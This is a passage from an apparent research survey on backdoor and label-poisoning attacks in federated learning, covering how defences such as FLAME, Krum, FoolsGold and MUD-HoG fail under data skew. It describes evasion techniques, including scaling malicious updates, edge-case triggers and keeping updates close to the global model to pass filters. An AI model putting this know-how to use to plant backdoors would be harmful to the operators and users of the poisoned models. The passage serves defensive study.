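The results with Gau(0.1) noise were nearly identical to those on an even split. This is a mild test, since even the noisiest client's images remain easy to learn from. Most defences also succeeded on FEMNIST, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the task's simplicity. Pooling many writers on each client probably helped too. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) notes that feature skew is hard to simulate unless a dataset has natural divisions, which may explain why such simple tests are common.

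FL-Defender failed under both noise and quantity skew, mainly because of how it builds its reference rather than because of the data. Its measurements clearly separated honest clients from malicious ones. However, it builds the reference by taking the median of each coordinate separately, and some of those medians came from malicious clients.

Quantity skew affected other defences because some clients have fewer than ten images under qDir(0.5). Honest clients with this little data overfit, so their models behave unusually on other clients' data and CrowdGuard flags them as malicious. A malicious client with ten images has only two poisoned ones, so its update carries little of the backdoor and is close to the honest updates. This makes it harder for FLAME and FreqFed to detect.

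Two of the paper's statements about FLAME under quantity skew appear to conflict. In the CIFAR-10 analysis, FLAME still identifies malicious clients at a high rate, but the comparison across four image datasets lists it among the three defences that quantity skew undermines. Both can be true if FLAME performed worse on CIFAR-10 but still met the success criterion, and failed on another dataset. The discussion does not give this result for each dataset, so it is safer to say that quantity skew weakens FLAME than that it defeats it.

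### Mixed skew in the loan data

On LOAN, where clients differ in how much data they hold and what kinds of applicant they have, seven of the nine defences failed. The two that succeeded were FL-Defender and FoolsGold, which had failed under every kind of label skew. The mix of loan outcomes is similar in all 51 states and territories, so honest clients' last layers differ little and the backdoor is easy to see in that layer.

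Ye and colleagues conclude that mixed skew is harder to defend against than a single kind. This is plausible, but LOAN also differs from the other datasets in that it is tabular, uses a different type of network and has about half as many clients. Running the same attack on loan records shuffled evenly between clients would show how much of the failure comes from skew.

### One class per client

In the most extreme case, each honest client holds data from only one class. Ye and colleagues combined this setting with an edge-case attack, in which malicious clients mislabel unusual examples of a class.

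Suppose one honest client has only ships and labels them "ship", while a malicious client has only seaplanes and labels them "frog". Each trains its model to assign one label to all its data. No honest client has seaplanes, so no honest update counteracts the malicious label. From the updates alone, the malicious client looks like another participant with its own class. This is a practical version of the argument behind the theoretical lower bounds.

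Eight of the nine defences failed in this test on CIFAR-10. FLDetector and FLShield even ranked malicious clients as more trustworthy than honest ones. The honest clients' updates pulled the global model in ten directions, while the malicious clients' updates were consistent with each other, so the model learned more from the attackers. As a result, FLDetector's predictions were more accurate for malicious clients than for honest ones, and FLShield gave malicious models better scores.

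FoolsGold succeeded because the malicious clients all drew their samples from the same distribution and sent very similar updates. In this test, they could be identified by that similarity, though not by whether their labels looked right. Ye and colleagues point out that attackers could avoid detection by adding random noise to their updates. A lone attacker could also avoid it, because no other malicious client would be sending similar updates.

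FoolsGold can also penalise honest clients. According to FedSurrogate's review of earlier defences, it does badly when honest updates happen to align. With ten classes and 25 clients per round, about four in five honest clients would share their class with another honest client in the same round. Their updates evidently remained less alike than the attackers' in this test, but may not if honest clients have very similar data.

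### Where each defence starts to fail

Ye and colleagues then took three of the best defences and increased label skew in small steps on two scales, from ten classes per client to one and from Dir(1.0) to Dir(0.1). In every case, they found a level at which the defence failed. On CIFAR-10, FLAME failed at one class per client and at around Dir(0.4). On CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes, FLShield already failed on an even split.

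FLAME's two limits are hard to reconcile. It failed at Dir(0.4), where a CIFAR-10 client has images from eight or nine of the ten classes on average, though in very unequal numbers, but it coped with clients that had only two classes. This is possibly because clients with two classes all have the same amount of data and many of them share a class, whereas a Dirichlet split also makes dataset sizes vary. Whatever the cause, the point at which FLAME fails depends on the type of split as well as its severity, so one limit cannot be converted into the other.

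Whether a defence works also depends on the strength of the attack. With two classes per client, FLAME failed when malicious clients made one pass over their data per round and succeeded when they made three or more. FoolsGold failed on the same split when attackers poisoned 20% of their data and succeeded at 40%. Heavier poisoning makes a malicious update stronger but also easier to spot, so a patient attacker may do better by poisoning less. Multi-metrics, FLTrust, FL-Defender and CrowdGuard did badly at every attack strength tested.

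Factors other than skew also make detection difficult. Defences did slightly worse on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and almost always failed on CINIC-10, which has 4.5 times as many images as CIFAR-10. They also failed more often with larger networks. On a hard task, honest clients' training diverges even when their data are similar, so some of the failures on CINIC-10 would have happened without skew.

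### How far the results generalise

Ye and colleagues expect better measurements and clustering to bring only marginal gains, because skew can change an update more than a backdoor does and a single missed update can contaminate the global model. Two other studies tested some of the same defences and found much lower attack success rates.

*Buffer is All You Need* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes its own defence and tests FLAME, FLTrust and FLDetector against four attacks. It also used 100 clients, but 20% were malicious, each malicious client poisoned half its data, and the server picked ten clients per round. The table gives the average success rate (%) of the four attacks on CIFAR-10.

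| Defence | Even split | Dir(0.3) | Two classes per client | Noise | Quantity skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2.4 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 5.3 | 14.0 |
| FLTrust | 1.4 | 10.8 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 21.1 |
| FLDetector | 3.8 | 8.8 | 15.0 | 9.3 | 25.3 |

Every kind of skew weakened these defences, as in the larger study, but almost every individual result was below 20%. Lyu and colleagues had no incentive to make competing defences look good, which makes the low figures more believable. Heavier poisoning probably explains part of the difference between the studies, since Ye and colleagues found that heavier poisoning was easier to detect. Dao and colleagues complain that papers in this field use inconsistent numbers of clients and attackers and different degrees of skew, and the difference between these two studies is a good example of the confusion this causes.

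The order of the skews also changed, with quantity skew the most harmful for all three defences even though the size distribution was the same qDir(0.5). Noise was no longer negligible, but its setting was 0.5 instead of 0.1. The label skew was milder than Dir(0.1), so although label skew mattered in both studies, it is unclear whether it is always the most harmful.

Ye and colleagues tested the nine defences almost entirely against DBA, reasoning that a defence that cannot stop such a simple attack will not stop a more advanced one. The second study, by Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, used CIFAR-10 at Dir(0.5) to compare DBA with an attack in which the same four malicious clients, out of 100, all used the complete trigger. With FLAME, attack success was 8.8% for DBA's split trigger and 27.7% for the complete one. With FLTrust, it was 6.6% and 20.6%.

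This supports the reasoning about failures, since DBA was the easier attack to stop, but it casts doubt on the successes. By the 20% standard, both defences would pass against DBA and fail against an ordinary trigger. Li and Dai, in *BackdoorIndicator*, likewise found that existing defences were inconsistent, especially when attackers made their updates statistically similar to honest ones. The trigger's layout also matters. Lian and colleagues found that, without a defence, DBA became stronger than the complete trigger on CIFAR-10 when its parts were moved to the four corners of the image. Ye and colleagues used one trigger size and position throughout and expected their findings to carry over to other sizes and positions.

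The FLTrust results also show how much the number of attackers matters. Lian and colleagues found that FLTrust accepted 58% of DBA's malicious updates, so it detected them about as poorly as in the larger study, where attack success was above 92%. But Lian and colleagues had only four malicious clients among 100 and picked ten clients per round, so about one malicious update got through every four rounds. In the larger study, with 30 malicious clients and 25 picked per round, three or four got through every round. FLTrust also gives doubtful updates less weight, which may be enough when there are few of them. A single missed update is therefore less dangerous than the pessimistic argument suggests, and a mediocre detector may be adequate if attackers are rare.

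Ye and colleagues also left out defences that repair the model after aggregation, apart from extras such as FLAME's noise. Lian and colleagues tried three such repairs on CIFAR-10 models, using 100 clean images. Fine-tuning the model and pruning its inactive parts both left the backdoor in place. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, cut attack success to between 12% and 58% but also lowered main accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. None of the three would have met the detection study's standard for success.

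Ye and colleagues recommend FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield when client data are only mildly uneven. Operators would struggle to apply this advice because the server doesn't see the clients' class mixes, so they can't easily tell whether the skew is milder than the Dir(0.4) threshold.

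## Feature skew: different writers, devices and rare inputs

Mild pixel noise made almost no difference to the defences that Ye and colleagues tested, but real differences in handwriting, cameras or location can be much greater. Such differences can affect an attack in two ways. Like label skew, they can push honest updates apart, which makes a malicious update harder to spot. They can also leave few or no honest clients with examples of certain inputs.

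The second effect can help an attacker even if honest updates agree closely. Suppose attackers hold $a$ examples of a rare input with the wrong label, and honest clients hold $h$ examples with the right one. If every example counts equally and the model can fit this input separately from all others, training settles on the probability $q$ of the wrong label that minimises

$$-a\log q - h\log(1-q), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{a}{a+h}$$

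With 30 poisoned examples and 270 honest ones, $q$ is 0.1. With 30 of each, it is 0.5, and with no honest examples it is 1, however few poisoned examples the attackers have. Real models also generalise from similar inputs, so honest clients' pictures of red cars partly correct a backdoor on green cars.

### Backdoors built on natural features

In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues built three backdoors of this kind from photographs in CIFAR-10: 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of a vertically striped wall. They gave these images only to the attacker, which labelled them "bird". The server picked 10 of 100 clients per round. A single malicious client raised attack success to almost 100% in one round by multiplying its update by 100 so that averaging would not cancel it out. The success rate then gradually fell as honest clients continued training.

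The researchers report that the attack also works when honest clients hold similar features, but the model then forgets the backdoor faster. They give no figures for this, though two of their other results are consistent with it. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one, even though the attacker trained on only 9 striped walls, compared with 27 green cars. They hypothesize that green cars are closer to honest clients' data, so honest updates are more likely to overwrite that backdoor. The comparison is weak evidence because it uses only three held-out photographs per backdoor, rotated and cropped to make 1,000 test images.

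The other result comes from word prediction, where backdoors triggered by common phrases faded faster than those triggered by rare ones. This result is easier to explain. About 94% of the model's parameters are word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own text. If hardly anyone else uses the trigger phrase, the parameters behind the backdoor mostly keep the values the attacker gave them.

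### Inputs from the tail of the distribution

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) turns this observation into a general method. It calls an input $x$ a $p$-edge-case if its probability $P(x)$ is above zero but at most some small $p$. The attacker collects such inputs, gives them a wrong label and mixes them with ordinary data. The paper tests this on five tasks.

| Task | Clients | Clients per round | Rare inputs | Attacker's label |
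|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 | 30 | Sevens from old Swedish church records | 1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 10 | People in certain ethnic dress | An unrelated class |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
| Next word on Reddit | 80,000 | 100 | Sentences about Athens | A negative word |

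The backdoors worked when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious, a far smaller share than in most of the experiments described so far. A dataset with too few rare images produced a weak backdoor, and so did one with only rare images.

Rare inputs have a geometric advantage too. Suppose an attacker wants to change one layer's output on a rare input by $c$ without changing its output on an ordinary input. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the signals that reach the layer from the two inputs. If $\Delta$ is the change in the layer's weights, then $\Delta z = c$ and $\Delta z' = 0$, so $\Delta(z - z') = c$ and

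$$\|\Delta\| \ge \frac{\|c\|}{\|z - z'\|}$$

Changing the output by 1 requires changing the weights by at least 10 if the signals are 0.1 apart, but possibly by only 0.5 if they are 2 apart. A backdoor on unusual inputs can therefore fit into a smaller update, which helps it pass defences that limit update size.

Wang and colleagues also gave honest clients none, half or 90% of the rare examples, with correct labels. The attack weakened on all five tasks as the honest share rose, which the formula for $q$ predicts, but it was still relatively strong when honest clients held half. This is the most direct test of the gap that feature skew can leave in honest clients' data. Most of the paper's other experiments provide little evidence about skew, because the rare images came from outside the training datasets and no honest client had any.

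### Filters that drop the clients who could correct the backdoor

Honest clients with rare inputs help counter such a backdoor, but their updates are also unusual. When Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest images between the attacker and ten honest clients on the CIFAR-10 task, Krum never selected an update from any of these eleven clients. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates, occasionally accepted clients with Southwest images, but only when several of the honest ones took part in the same round.

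The filter did keep out an attacker that simply trained on poisoned data. But an attacker that could alter its training procedure, and kept its model within a set distance of the global one, got past every defence tested, including Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median. Krum strengthened this attack because it sometimes ignored honest updates and accepted the malicious one. In the formula, a filter that drops the honest holders of a rare input reduces $h$ to zero and leaves $a$ unchanged.

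Even without a filter, honest clients correct the model only irregularly when few of them hold the rare images. If ten honest clients hold all the correctly labelled examples and the server picks 10 of 200 clients at random each round, about 59% of rounds include none of those ten.

A second experiment showed that defences can harm honest users. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 clients and gave one honest client 588 extra photographs of WOW Airlines planes, correctly labelled. Krum excluded both the attacker and this client, so the backdoor failed, but the model recognised WOW planes poorly. Adding noise to the global model had a similar side effect, reducing accuracy more on Southwest planes than on ordinary images.

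### When the attacker's inputs are too unusual

Wang and colleagues excluded inputs of zero probability because completely foreign data are easier to detect than rare data. *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) studies backdoors built from data outside the training distribution and proposes a defence, BNGuard, that exploits how detectable such data are. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the mean and variance of the signals passing through them. Foreign training data shift these averages noticeably, so BNGuard drops clients whose averages deviate. It worked well in the paper's tests, but under strong feature skew an honest hospital with an unusual scanner could shift the same averages.

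An attacker may also plant a weaker backdoor if their data come from a different domain than the one where the backdoor must work. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) tested this in ordinary centralised training, with poisoned images from ImageNet and test images from CIFAR-10. Attack success fell as fewer of the poisoned images came from CIFAR-10. Feature skew may therefore hinder an attacker who hijacks clients in one domain to target another. Zawad and colleagues found a similar effect when a mismatch in class mix weakened the attacks they tested.

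### Tests on natural domains

Attack research has studied feature skew much less than label skew. *FL-CLEANER* observes that most studies of uneven data combine label and quantity skew. For example, *Fisher Calibration for Backdoor-Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, by Huang, Ye and colleagues, presents a defence for clients with differing data and tests it on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, none of which has natural domains.

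*Robust Adversarial Defenses in Federated Learning* (2025) is an exception. Li, Wu and colleagues developed one way of dividing data that creates label skew and another that creates feature skew, with a measurable degree of skew in each. They then tested classical defences against recent untargeted attacks. Uneven data and attacks had similar effects on the model but disrupted training in different ways, and the researchers concluded that the combination could cause severe damage. They also found that uneven data made the clients' models differ more from one another, which made it harder for a defence to preserve accuracy while resisting the attack. These conclusions cover uneven data in general, so they don't show whether feature skew is as harmful as label skew.

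The most detailed backdoor results on natural domains come from *DoBlock* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used two image collections. Digits combines four sets of numerals, including handwritten ones and photographed house numbers. PACS contains paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. *DoBlock* divided 20 clients equally among each collection's four domains and made 40% of the clients in each domain malicious. All clients took part in each of the 200 rounds, and the attack ran during the last 100. The table gives average attack success in percent, for attackers who all used the complete trigger and for attackers who each used part of it. An asterisk marks runs in which main accuracy was below 20%.

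| Method | Digits, complete trigger | Digits, split trigger | PACS, complete trigger | PACS, split trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4 | 98.5 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 98.6 | 87.8 | 100 | 93.1 |
| Geometric median | 99.4 | 100* | 77.3 | 27.4 |
| FLAME | 95.9 | 94.3 | 100 | 7.0 |
| FoolsGold | 80.6 | 49.7 | 48.2 | 20.8 |
| Multi-metrics | 33.4 | 1.4 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| FLTrust | 100* | 100* | 100* | 100* |
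| DoBlock | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

DoBlock, the paper's own defence, never averages the parts of the model that predict labels, so a backdoor cannot spread from one client to another. The established defences mostly failed, though their results varied with the trigger and dataset. FLAME stopped the split trigger on PACS but had no effect on the complete one. Multi-metrics stopped the split trigger on Digits but not on PACS.

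The starred results are probably not backdoors in the usual sense, because FLTrust had apparently ruined the model. Main accuracy under FLTrust was about 12% on Digits and 15% to 20% on PACS. A model that gave every input the attacker's label would score 100% on attack success and about 10% on main accuracy with ten equally common classes, or 14% with seven.

Tan and colleagues attribute the failures to domain differences, but their main comparison can't establish this. Their Dir(0.5) split also gave the clients label skew, and a 40% share of attackers is high even for this field. Plain averaging was already performing almost as badly as it could. A cleaner experiment would change only how the same pooled data is divided, giving each client one domain in one run and a random mix of all four in the other.

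The accuracy figures for each domain are better evidence. Under the complete-trigger attack with plain averaging, the PACS model's accuracy was 91% on photographs and 89% on sketches. With FLAME, it was 99.7% on photographs and 42% on sketches, and the backdoor still worked every time. FLAME probably kept the clients with photographs and dropped many of those with sketches, as Krum did to clients with images of Southwest planes.

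The reassuring results for mild noise therefore probably do not carry over to domains as different as photographs and sketches. It is much less clear how large the difference must be before those results stop holding. Two hospital scanners, for example, may differ by more than mild noise but by far less than a photograph differs from a sketch.

### Grouping clients by their inputs

When one model has to serve very different domains, honest clients look like outliers to one another. Clustered federated learning avoids this by sorting clients into groups and training a separate model for each. In *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions*, Zhang, Williams and Toni (2025) tested whether clustering also isolates clients with backdoored data.

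In the EMD-CFL method, each client runs its images through the early layers of its own model and of another client's model. These layers turn each image into a shorter list of numbers called an embedding. The server receives a scrambled version of the embeddings that preserves the distances between them. It then calculates the earth mover's distance between the two clients' data, the least total movement needed to turn one set of embeddings into the other. Two clients join the same group if this distance is not much larger than the distance between one client's own training and validation data.

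The researchers built two backdoor tests. In the first, 30 clients held coloured digits. A third had purple digits, a third had digits in one shade of green, and a third had digits whose shade of green depended on the digit. A model trained on the last group's data learns to classify digits by shade instead of shape. In the second, 15 clients held CIFAR-10 images, and a third of them had a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the corner whose colour depended on the class. The table gives accuracy on normal images and on images whose shade or patch the researchers changed to mislead the model.

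| Method | Groups clients by | Digits, normal | Digits, changed | CIFAR-10, normal | CIFAR-10, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMD-CFL | Embeddings | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| PACFL | Raw inputs | 95.6 | 81.6 | 97.7 | 84.6 |
| IFCA | Error of each group's model | 98.5 | 98.2 | 97.6 | 77.7 |
| CFL | Gradients | 98.4 | 96.0 | 92.4 | 39.9 |

EMD-CFL separated the backdoored clients perfectly in both tests. Two methods not in the table, FlexCFL and CFLGP, also did so on the digits by the end of training. No other method did so on CIFAR-10, even though the researchers gave the rival clustering methods the correct number of groups or tuned them to find it.

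These attackers were unusually easy to find by their inputs, because every image they held carried the tell-tale feature. Let $P$ be the distribution of clean embeddings and $Q$ that of backdoored ones, with the embedding model fixed. If a client poisons only a fraction $\lambda$ of its data, the earth mover's distance $W$ shrinks in proportion:

$$W\big((1-\lambda)P + \lambda Q,\; P\big) = \lambda\, W(Q, P)$$

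If poisoning all of the data produced a distance of 0.10, poisoning 20% of it would produce 0.02, which is within the method's default tolerance of 0.025. An attacker who changed only the labels of ordinary images would not shift the inputs. The server also relies on clients to compute their embeddings honestly, so a malicious client could send embeddings of clean images.

A method that uses fewer resources has a similar weakness. In *Discovering Collaboration from Novelty* (Domini, Aguzzi and colleagues, 2026), each client trains a small network on its own data to imitate a fixed random network. If client $j$'s network imitates poorly on client $i$'s data, those data are new to client $j$, and the two clients probably belong in different groups. The method was designed for honest clients, and a malicious one could train its small network on more varied data to appear to fit into several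 groups.

Grouping clients also changes the share of them that are attackers. Zhang and colleagues divided PACS among 18 clients, and EMD-CFL correctly sorted them into groups of three clients with photographs, four with paintings, four with cartoons and seven with sketches. The researchers didn't run an attack on this split, but one malicious client would be about 6% of the whole federation and a third of the photograph group.

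## Wrong labels and poor data: telling careless clients from malicious ones

A hospital with an unusual scanner and one with careless records both send unusual updates, but only the second has bad data. Suppose the software at one clinic mistakenly labels every melanoma as a harmless mole, and an attacker at another clinic makes the same change on purpose. If both clinics then train normally on similar images, the server receives similar updates, and nothing in them shows which clinic's labels were changed on purpose.

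Security researchers often treat careless and malicious clients as one problem. *FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), for example, lists faulty sensors alongside poisoning attacks as Byzantine failures. That is reasonable if the only goal is to protect the model in the current round. But an operator would want to ban an attacker and keep a careless clinic, perhaps giving its updates less weight while asking it to correct its records. Attackers, unlike faulty sensors, can also adapt to a defence.

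### Random errors, systematic errors and degraded inputs

*FNBench* (2025), a benchmark of 18 methods for federated training with noisy labels, distinguishes synthetic noise, human annotation errors and systematic errors. The most important distinction for a server trying to detect attackers is whether the errors are random, follow a pattern, or affect the inputs instead of the labels.

Attackers can imitate random labeling errors, systematic labeling errors and poor-quality inputs. *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) defines untargeted label flipping as giving samples a wrong label at random with probability γ. An annotator with an error rate of γ produces the same kind of data. The targeted version changes the labels of one class, as a systematic error would. The paper's "sample poisoning" adds a disturbance to some inputs but leaves their labels unchanged, as a dirty lens does.

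Random errors do the least damage because they are spread across many wrong labels. With ten classes and an error rate of 60%, the right label still appears on 40% of the images of a class, and each wrong label on fewer than 7%. Given enough data, a model can still learn which label is right. If a systematic error labels cats as dogs, the model learns the wrong label once the error affects more than half of the cat pictures.

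Honest labelling mistakes can also help an attacker. Suppose 100 training images show the digit 1, and attackers hold 30 of them, all relabelled as 7. If every image counts equally and honest clients label theirs correctly, the right label wins by 70 to 30. But if honest clients mislabel 40% of their 1s as 7s, the wrong label wins by 58 to 42. If the same number of honest mistakes are spread evenly across the other nine digits, the right label still wins, by 42 to about 33.

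Random errors also look different at different stages of training. Take the part of the gradient that concerns a classifier's $K$ output scores for one image. It equals $p - y$, where $p$ lists the probabilities the model gives each class and $y$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If a client's labels are wrong at random with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected gradient is

$$p - \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon K}{K-1}\right) y - \frac{\varepsilon}{K-1}\mathbf{1}$$

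where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. An untrained model gives every class a probability of $1/K$, and the expression then simplifies to $(1 - \frac{\varepsilon K}{K-1})(p-y)$. With ten classes and 20% wrong labels, the careless client pushes in the same direction as a careful one, only 22% less strongly. Once the model has learned the right answers, the careful client's gradient is close to zero, but the careless client still pushes, now in the opposite direction. It looks honest at first and increasingly like an attacker later.

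Systematic mislabelling is the hardest case because it can match a targeted attack in every round. A server would have to rely on context. Annotators tend to confuse things that look alike, so a client that labels 1s as 7s may well be honest, while one that labels trousers as sneakers probably isn't. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) proposes a defence that takes the parameters attached to the output for the class under attack, reduces them to two dimensions and plots them to reveal the clients who flip labels. However, an honest client that mislabels the same class would move the same parameters, so it could be blacklisted, which is one of the responses the paper suggests.

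Another clue is whether a client's labels change between rounds. A careless client's wrong labels stay the same, while an attacker may relabel its data to suit the current global model. But an attacker who knows this can choose a plausible error and keep it in every round.

A client with degraded inputs is easier to tell from a label-flipping attacker because its labels are correct and its updates still train the model toward the correct classes, though less effectively. Its updates are more likely to resemble attacks that add random noise.

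### Sorting clients by their history

Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, tried to separate honest, unreliable and malicious clients within a single training run. They call an honest client unreliable if some of its data is low-quality. They want to keep such clients because a cheap camera may still capture classes that few other clients have.

Their method, MUD-HoG, uses two histories for each client. The short history is the average of its last three updates, which smooths out chance variation. The long history is the sum of all its updates, which shows where the client has been pushing the model overall. In each round, the server works through four steps:

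1. It drops clients whose short history points away from the median one, meaning that the cosine similarity is negative. These should be attackers who reverse their updates.
2. It clusters the remaining short histories. The smaller cluster should contain unreliable clients and attackers who add random noise to their updates. The server sorts this cluster by distance from the median, finds the widest gap and drops the clients beyond it.
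3. It splits the long histories of the remaining clients into two clusters and drops the smaller one, which should contain the label flippers.
4. It compares the directions of the remaining short histories with the median, finds the widest gap again and halves the weight of the clients on the far side. These should be the unreliable ones.

Gupta and colleagues tested this with 40 clients on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST. The data was split mildly unevenly, at Dir(0.9), and training lasted 40 rounds. Between 5 and 19 clients were malicious, using a mixture of reversed updates, added noise and flipped labels. Another 1 to 4 were unreliable, with half of their images blurred and only a random 30% of their data used for training.

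With 11 malicious and three unreliable clients, MUD-HoG identified every type by round 6. As the malicious share rose from 12.5% to 47.5%, its accuracy fell by about half a point on MNIST and by 0.7 to 1.5 points on Fashion-MNIST. Under the geometric median, accuracy fell by 9 to 13 points. But the strongest alternatives, Multi-Krum on MNIST and the coordinate-wise median on Fashion-MNIST, were never more than 1.5 points behind MUD-HoG, and neither distinguishes unreliable clients from malicious ones.

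The test also doesn't cover the hardest case, an honest client with systematic labelling errors, because the unreliable clients' labels were correct. Such a client would push the model consistently in one direction, and the third step would probably drop it along with the label flippers. The unreliable clients also had less training data than the others, so it's unclear whether MUD-HoG recognised them by their blurred images or their small training sets.

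The reported detection ratio counts the rounds in which the server correctly identifies a client of a given type, and false alarms about honest clients don't lower it. The third and fourth steps nearly always flag someone, because splitting clients into two clusters produces a smaller cluster even when nobody has flipped a label, and any list of unequal numbers has a widest gap. Every experiment included at least three label flippers and one unreliable client, so the results don't show what happens without them.

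Gupta and colleagues assume that malicious clients are in the minority and attack in every round. The server also needs individual updates from the same clients over many rounds, which secure aggregation would hide. They did not test backdoors.

### Reliability scores instead of categories

A server can avoid deciding what a client is and simply give doubtful clients less weight. Kirilenko, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference*, take this approach. Their method, FedCRF, starts by giving each client a reliability score between 0 and 1. The geometric version of the score is

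$$\rho_i = \sigma(2c_i - d_i - 0.5h_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the cosine similarity between the client's update and the coordinate-wise median, $d_i$ is its distance from that median relative to the typical client's, $h_i$ measures how unusually long the update is, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A client with a similarity of 0.5, a typical distance and a typical length scores 0.5. One with a similarity of −0.5 and one and a half times the typical distance scores 0.08. FedCRF then adjusts the scores so that clients with similar updates get similar ones, and multiplies each client's usual weight by the result.

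In tests on CIFAR-10, attackers who reversed their updates had a reliability close to zero from the first round. Honest clients with 80% wrong labels fell to that level by round 8, and those with 50% wrong labels by round 15. This delay fits the calculation above, in which random errors first weaken an update and later reverse it. Clients with noisy images kept a reliability of 0.15 to 0.2, compared with about 0.3 for clean clients. The geometric score therefore eventually rated careless labellers about as low as attackers, but rated clients with poor images higher.

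A second version scores clients by whether their models reduce the error on a small dataset held by the server, which has ten examples per class. Clients with wrong labels still scored 0.15 to 0.25 because their updates helped early in training.

The table shows accuracy in percent when 30% of clients trained on images with heavy random noise and there was no attack. Fed-ISIC2019 is a set of skin images from six medical centres.

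| Dataset | Plain average, clean | Plain average, noisy | Geometric score, noisy | Server-data score, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| FEMNIST | 74.0 | 72.4 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| Fed-ISIC2019 | 68.3 | 53.3 | 62.0 | 54.4 |

Poor images alone lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on the skin images, as large a drop as many attacks cause. Giving noisy clients less weight recovered a good part of the loss on CIFAR-10. On the skin images, only the geometric score helped much, and on FEMNIST, little accuracy had been lost.

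Kirilenko and colleagues tested attackers and clients with poor data separately, so their results don't show whether an attacker could hide among careless clients. Their backdoor results suggest that an attacker might not need to hide. On FEMNIST, with 20% of clients malicious, both scores reduced the success of targeted label flipping to zero, yet two backdoor attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. The scores roughly track ordinary accuracy, which wrong labels reduce but a good backdoor leaves intact. They may therefore remove a careless client's influence but not a competent attacker's.

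FedVal also scores updates on a small validation set at the server. Valadi and colleagues object to defences that remove a fixed number of outliers, because the server doesn't know how many clients are malicious. They report that FedVal withstood attacks in which 80% of clients were malicious, which is possible because the server has trusted data. But a validation score measures whether an update is useful, so it can't identify the sender's intent either.

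The server can also ask each client how well the global model predicts its local labels, as in *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025). A label flipper should report low accuracy, unless it lies. But a model predicts some classes better than others, so honest clients with different class mixes also report different accuracies. Under severe label skew with no attackers, a server that used the unadjusted reports excluded an average of 18.3 out of 20 honest clients. AntiFLipper's adjustments reduced this to zero. With moderate skew and 40% of clients flipping all their labels, it detected every attacker and excluded no honest clients. It still detected every attacker when reports were false.

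Those adjustments deal with differences in class mix, but not with wrong labels. If 40% of an honest client's labels are wrong, even a perfect model agrees with only 60% of them. A client that truthfully reports this low agreement could look just like an attacker.

Existing detectors also often reject clients whose data are fine. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, ran several of them on moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data with no attackers. FLAME classified only 57% of the honest clients correctly and FLDetector 65%, while DeepSight made no mistakes. These figures need some caution, because the paper also reports 94% for a variant of its own defence that accepts only clients whose error is at or below the median, a rule that should reject about half of them. Still, if clean but uneven data cause this many false alarms, detectors are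 likely to mistake careless clients for malicious ones.

### When plain averaging is safer

If the server can't tell careless clients from malicious ones, it could stop trying and average everything. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, show that this can be the best response to wrong labels. In their definition, a poisoned client has any fraction of wrong labels and otherwise follows the protocol exactly. The definition says nothing about intent, so the result applies equally to honest mistakes. It depends on three quantities:

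- The attacker share $\delta$ is the fraction of clients with poisoned labels.
- The heterogeneity $\xi$ is the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient.
- The disturbance $A$ is the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the average honest gradient.

An attacker who can send any update can make $A$ as large as it likes, but one who can only change labels cannot. In a single-layer classifier, an image's gradient for each class is its pixel values multiplied by $p - y$, where $p$ is the model's probability for that class and $y$ is 1 if the image has that label and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for ship. With the right label, the multipliers are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the gradient is 0.37 times as long as the vector of pixel values. If the attacker relabels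 the cat as a ship, the multipliers become 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9, and the gradient is 1.16 times as long as that vector. This ratio can't exceed 1.41 for any label, because the probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, and the attacker can't lengthen the gradient further without changing the pixels.

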